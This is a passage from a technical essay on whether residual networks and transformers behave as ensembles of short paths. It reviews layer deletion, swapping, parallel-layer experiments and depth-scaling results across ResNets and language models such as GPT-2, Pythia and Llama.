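The researchers also trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, which reduced the average path length to 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Training evidently doesn't need all 54 blocks at once. It is less clear that 11-block paths are enough by themselves, because each batch still went through 23 blocks in sequence, and each block read the combined output of the ones before it.

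### Do short paths make a transition unnecessary?

A path of 5 to 17 blocks is long enough to include a conversion, so these results don't show that information can reach the output without one. Suppose 18 of the 54 blocks can each do the converting. About 99.4% of paths through 11 randomly chosen blocks would include at least one of the 18, and so would fit the per-path reading. Deleting one of the 18 might have little effect because the other 17 would remain.

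The deletions are better evidence against a common location for the conversion. If one ordinary block did all the conversion, removing it should have ruined the classifier, but removing any single ordinary block did not.

A path with almost no gradient could also contribute a lot to the prediction, and the opposite can happen too. For example, a block that outputs 5 for every input above 1 adds 5 to the result when its input is 3, but its gradient there is zero.

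The downsampling blocks, which reduce the image's resolution, are the best candidates for a mandatory crossing in these networks. Removing them did more damage than removing other blocks, especially on ImageNet. The shortcut around such a block can't pass its input on unchanged, because the shape of the data changes there. Veit and colleagues kept any projection on the shortcut when they deleted the block, so even the path that skips every block has to go through these changes of shape.

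But the designers built this crossing into the architecture, and reducing an image's resolution is not the same as turning it into a class label. Removing these blocks also did only modest damage, which seemed smaller in a network trained with stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training. In a transformer, the residual stream has the same shape at every depth and the shortcuts pass it on unchanged, so any mandatory crossing would have to come from training.

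### Can nonlinear blocks form separate subnetworks?

In 2016, Wu, Shen and van den Hengel objected that we can't split a nonlinear block's output among the parts of its input, so we can't run the eight paths through three blocks as separate subnetworks and add up their outputs.

The best reply is a theorem by Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*. They multiply each block's output by a number $\lambda$, which is 1 in an ordinary network, and expand the whole network in powers of $\lambda$. For a starting vector $z$ and blocks $F_1, \dots, F_n$, the result is

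$$z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The first term leads to the direct path. Each term in the next sum applies one block to the starting vector alone, which gives a single-block path. The two-block terms replace the later block $F_j$ with its derivative at $z$, a matrix that describes how the block responds to small changes in its input. The expansion therefore gives an ensemble, but its terms don't feed the output of one block straight into another.

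If $z = 1$ and both blocks square their input, then without scaling the first block gives $1 + 1 = 2$ and the second gives $2 + 4 = 6$.

 The expansion splits this 6 as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Direct path | Single blocks | Second order | Third order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.221 |

Running the four paths separately and adding their outputs would give 4 instead of 6, because squaring 1 twice gives only 1. A term's order also isn't quite the same as path length, since the third-order term here involves just two blocks.

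The short terms account for nearly everything when $\lambda$ is small, but may not when it is 1. Dherin and Munn found that networks without normalization became harder to train as they got deeper, but that setting $\lambda = 1/n$ let them train networks with thousands of layers. With 54 blocks, this gives the single-block terms a combined weight of 1 and the 1,431 pairs 0.49. Accuracy was better with a larger $\lambda$ of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives longer terms more weight.

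The reply therefore works fully for the direct path, which is a separate term for any value of $\lambda$. It works less well for a single late block in a trained transformer, because $F_i(z)$ is what the block would output if its input were the bare embedding, and the real stream at that depth may be very different from the embedding.

### Does the ensemble get deeper during training?

Littwin and Wolf raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that the paths that matter most start out shorter than half the network's depth and get longer during training, mainly because normalization layers learn to rescale the blocks. A network that begins as an ensemble of shallow networks might therefore become an ensemble of deep ones.

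However, Veit and colleagues measured gradients in an already trained network, so the range of 5 to 17 blocks includes any deepening that had already occurred. Their network trained on 23 blocks at a time also reached a normal error rate without using the longest paths in training.

The objection still matters for conclusions drawn from early in training, and the language-model evidence partly supports it. For example, bigram subnetworks in Pythia spread to more layers as training continues. But even if longer paths become more important, the shorter ones don't disappear, and the direct path can become more or less useful at any stage.

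### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Researchers later repeated these experiments on transformers, usually treating a layer's attention heads and MLP as one unit. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleting the first layer greatly increased the loss, while deleting any other layer had almost no visible effect on it.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust. The first layer was again an exception, since deleting or moving it made the models spread their probability over many tokens.

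In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one, as we would expect if the two layers mostly add to the residual stream without depending on each other. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, but the two families differ in several ways. GPT-2 has smaller layers and was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and may encourage redundancy.

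Lad and colleagues suggest that the second half of a model makes predictions by a kind of voting. In one test, they trained probes on neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens, to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes trained on several neurons did better than those trained on one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This fits the voting account, but a probe with more inputs usually does better anyway, so the result is weak evidence that the model combines the neurons in the same way.

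Garcia (2026) points out in *No Free Swap* that swapping two layers and replacing one with the other test different kinds of similarity. A swap keeps both layers in the network, so it tests whether their order matters. Copying one layer's weights over another's tests whether one layer can perform the other's function. Garcia measured the effect of each change with KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

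In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, he tried replacements for all 276 pairs of layers. The divergence was below 0.10 nats for 98 pairs, and the most similar layers were mostly between layers 4 and 8, counting from zero. But neither test reliably predicts the effect of removing a layer. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen using a standard measure of similarity between the layers' vectors raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 9.6%, while removing the one chosen using the swap test raised it by only 2.5%.

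### Running the middle layers side by side

Deleting a layer removes short and long paths together. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran an experiment that separates them better. Instead of running the middle layers of Llama2-7B one after another, they gave all of them the same input and averaged the results. If $x$ is the stream before $M$ middle layers and $F_i$ is what layer $i$ adds to it, the next layer receives

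$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(x)$$

Each path can now enter at most one of these layers. This is also the start of Dherin and Munn's expansion with $\lambda = 1/M$, except that $x$ is the residual stream after the early layers rather than the embedding.

Performance fell gradually as more layers ran in parallel, but it fell less than when the researchers skipped the same layers. The middle layers could therefore contribute something useful without using each other's output. The exception was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where running layers in parallel did much more harm. Solving a problem with several steps may require one layer to build on the result of another.

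Feeding the averaged output back into the same layers, for three rounds in total, did clearly better than a single round. A path can then enter up to three of the middle layers. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel. This suggests that the model needs to apply some layers in sequence, even if it can do without their exact order.

The middle layers do different things, even if they form an ensemble. Sun and colleagues found that replacing all of them with copies of the central layer did more harm than any other change they tried, including skipping them. Running them in random order was among the least harmful changes.

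### Independent layers in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked more closely at which layers depend on each other. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers and the final prediction changed. They used ten problems from GSM8K and recorded the largest change so that they wouldn't miss a layer that matters only occasionally.

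Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and little effect on predictions at later positions, but it still affected the prediction at the same position. Layers in the second half therefore seem largely to refine the current prediction independently of one another.

Several other measures change at about the same depth. From the middle onward, layers add less relative to the norm of the residual stream, and they tend to reinforce what is already there, whereas many earlier layers partly cancel it. The logit lens predictions also start to approach the final prediction. So this model has something like a transition in the middle, although no single layer is necessary for it.

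A path from the middle of the network to the output may enter just one late layer, but the information it carries may already have gone through dozens of modules in the first half. Independence between late layers therefore doesn't show that a short path from the embedding is useful.

The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen3-32B, the layers before about layer 40 seem to work mostly independently, and later layers then start to use their outputs. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* finds that Qwen2.5 models underuse their depth across a range of sizes and training methods.

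 The models in that 2025 paper have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and include versions trained for long reasoning.

### Averaging across similar layers

If many layers do similar work independently, adding more of them should help as averaging more measurements does. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* to predict how the loss depends on depth. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers supplies $1/\ell$ of the required change, with an independent error of about the same relative size. The combined error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink like $1/\ell$, halving when the number of layers doubles.

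They tested this on about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes, by fitting

$$\text{loss} = E + A\,w^{-a} + B\,\ell^{-b} + C\,T^{-c}$$

where $w$ is the width of the stream, $T$ is the amount of training data and $E$ is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent for depth, $b$, came out at 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3, which agrees with the prediction of 1.

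Other mechanisms could produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate much deeper ones. When the deeper network's layers were unrelated to each other, the exponent was close to 1. When its layers all had the same weights, so that the vector changed smoothly with depth, the exponent was also close to 1 at first and rose to about 3 only after enough training. They favour averaging partly because successive updates in real models have little in common, which doesn't fit a smooth path, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations.

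They also found that the middle layers of Pythia models turn the stream by small and fairly even angles, and that the average angle shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$. Small angles are easy to misread. If a stream already contains 30 perpendicular vectors of equal length, adding another turns it by only 10 degrees, even though the new vector is entirely different from the others. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make this point with a measure of how many distinct states a network passes through. Even if every layer adds something unrelated to all the others, a network with $L$ layers scores only

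$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is less than 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested scored lower still, largely because the layers' updates resemble each other. They warn against taking a low score as evidence that a model wastes its layers. Accumulation alone doesn't explain the Pythia angles, though, because adding equal perpendicular vectors would make the average angle shrink only like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$.

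A network can average across layers and still have a transition. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups that do different work, with similar layers inside each group. In Pythia-12B, they disrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt that should lead to "Seattle", and then restored one vector at a time. Restoring a vector in either of two separate groups of layers could recover the answer. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one to extract the city. Every useful path might have to go through at least one layer in a group, and deleting a single layer wouldn't reveal this because the others in the group would do its work.

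### Are the first and last layers exceptions?

The deletion and swapping experiments agree about the start of the network but not about the end:

| Study | Model | First layer or layers | Last layer or layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2 | Deletion or swap ruins predictions | Swap does little harm |
| Lad and colleagues | Pythia | Deletion or swap ruins predictions | Swap ruins predictions |
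| Sun and colleagues | Llama2-7B | Skipping does severe damage | More sensitive than the middle |
| Garcia | GPT-2 Medium | Replacement changes predictions greatly | Conflicting results |

Garcia reports a divergence above 2.0 for every pair that includes the first or last layer, but also a divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, all except the first. These results contradict each other for the last two layers, which are neighbours. The harmless swap that Lad and colleagues found in GPT-2 fits the lower figure better, although a swap is a gentler test than a replacement.

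A model's last layer can be essential even when some useful paths bypass it. Its only role may be to cancel a leftover high score for the current token. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the last few layers.

The first layer is a stronger candidate for a transition that all useful paths must cross. Lad and colleagues describe it as an extension of the embedding, and nearly every later component has been trained to use its output. Deleting it is therefore a poor test of the direct path, because the deletion also disrupts the later layers. Suppose the direct path contributes 2 towards "Obama" and the later layers normally add 3. Without the first layer, the later layers receive unfamiliar input and might subtract 6 instead. The prediction then fails even though the direct path still contributes 2.

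These effects can be separated in Pythia because its attention heads and MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP reads only the current token's embedding. With the final divisor fixed, the path from the embedding through that MLP to the unembedding is therefore an exact term of the logits, which it isn't in GPT-2. Subtracting only that term from the logits, as in the test proposed earlier for the direct path, would measure what this short path contributes without disrupting later layers the way deleting the whole layer does.
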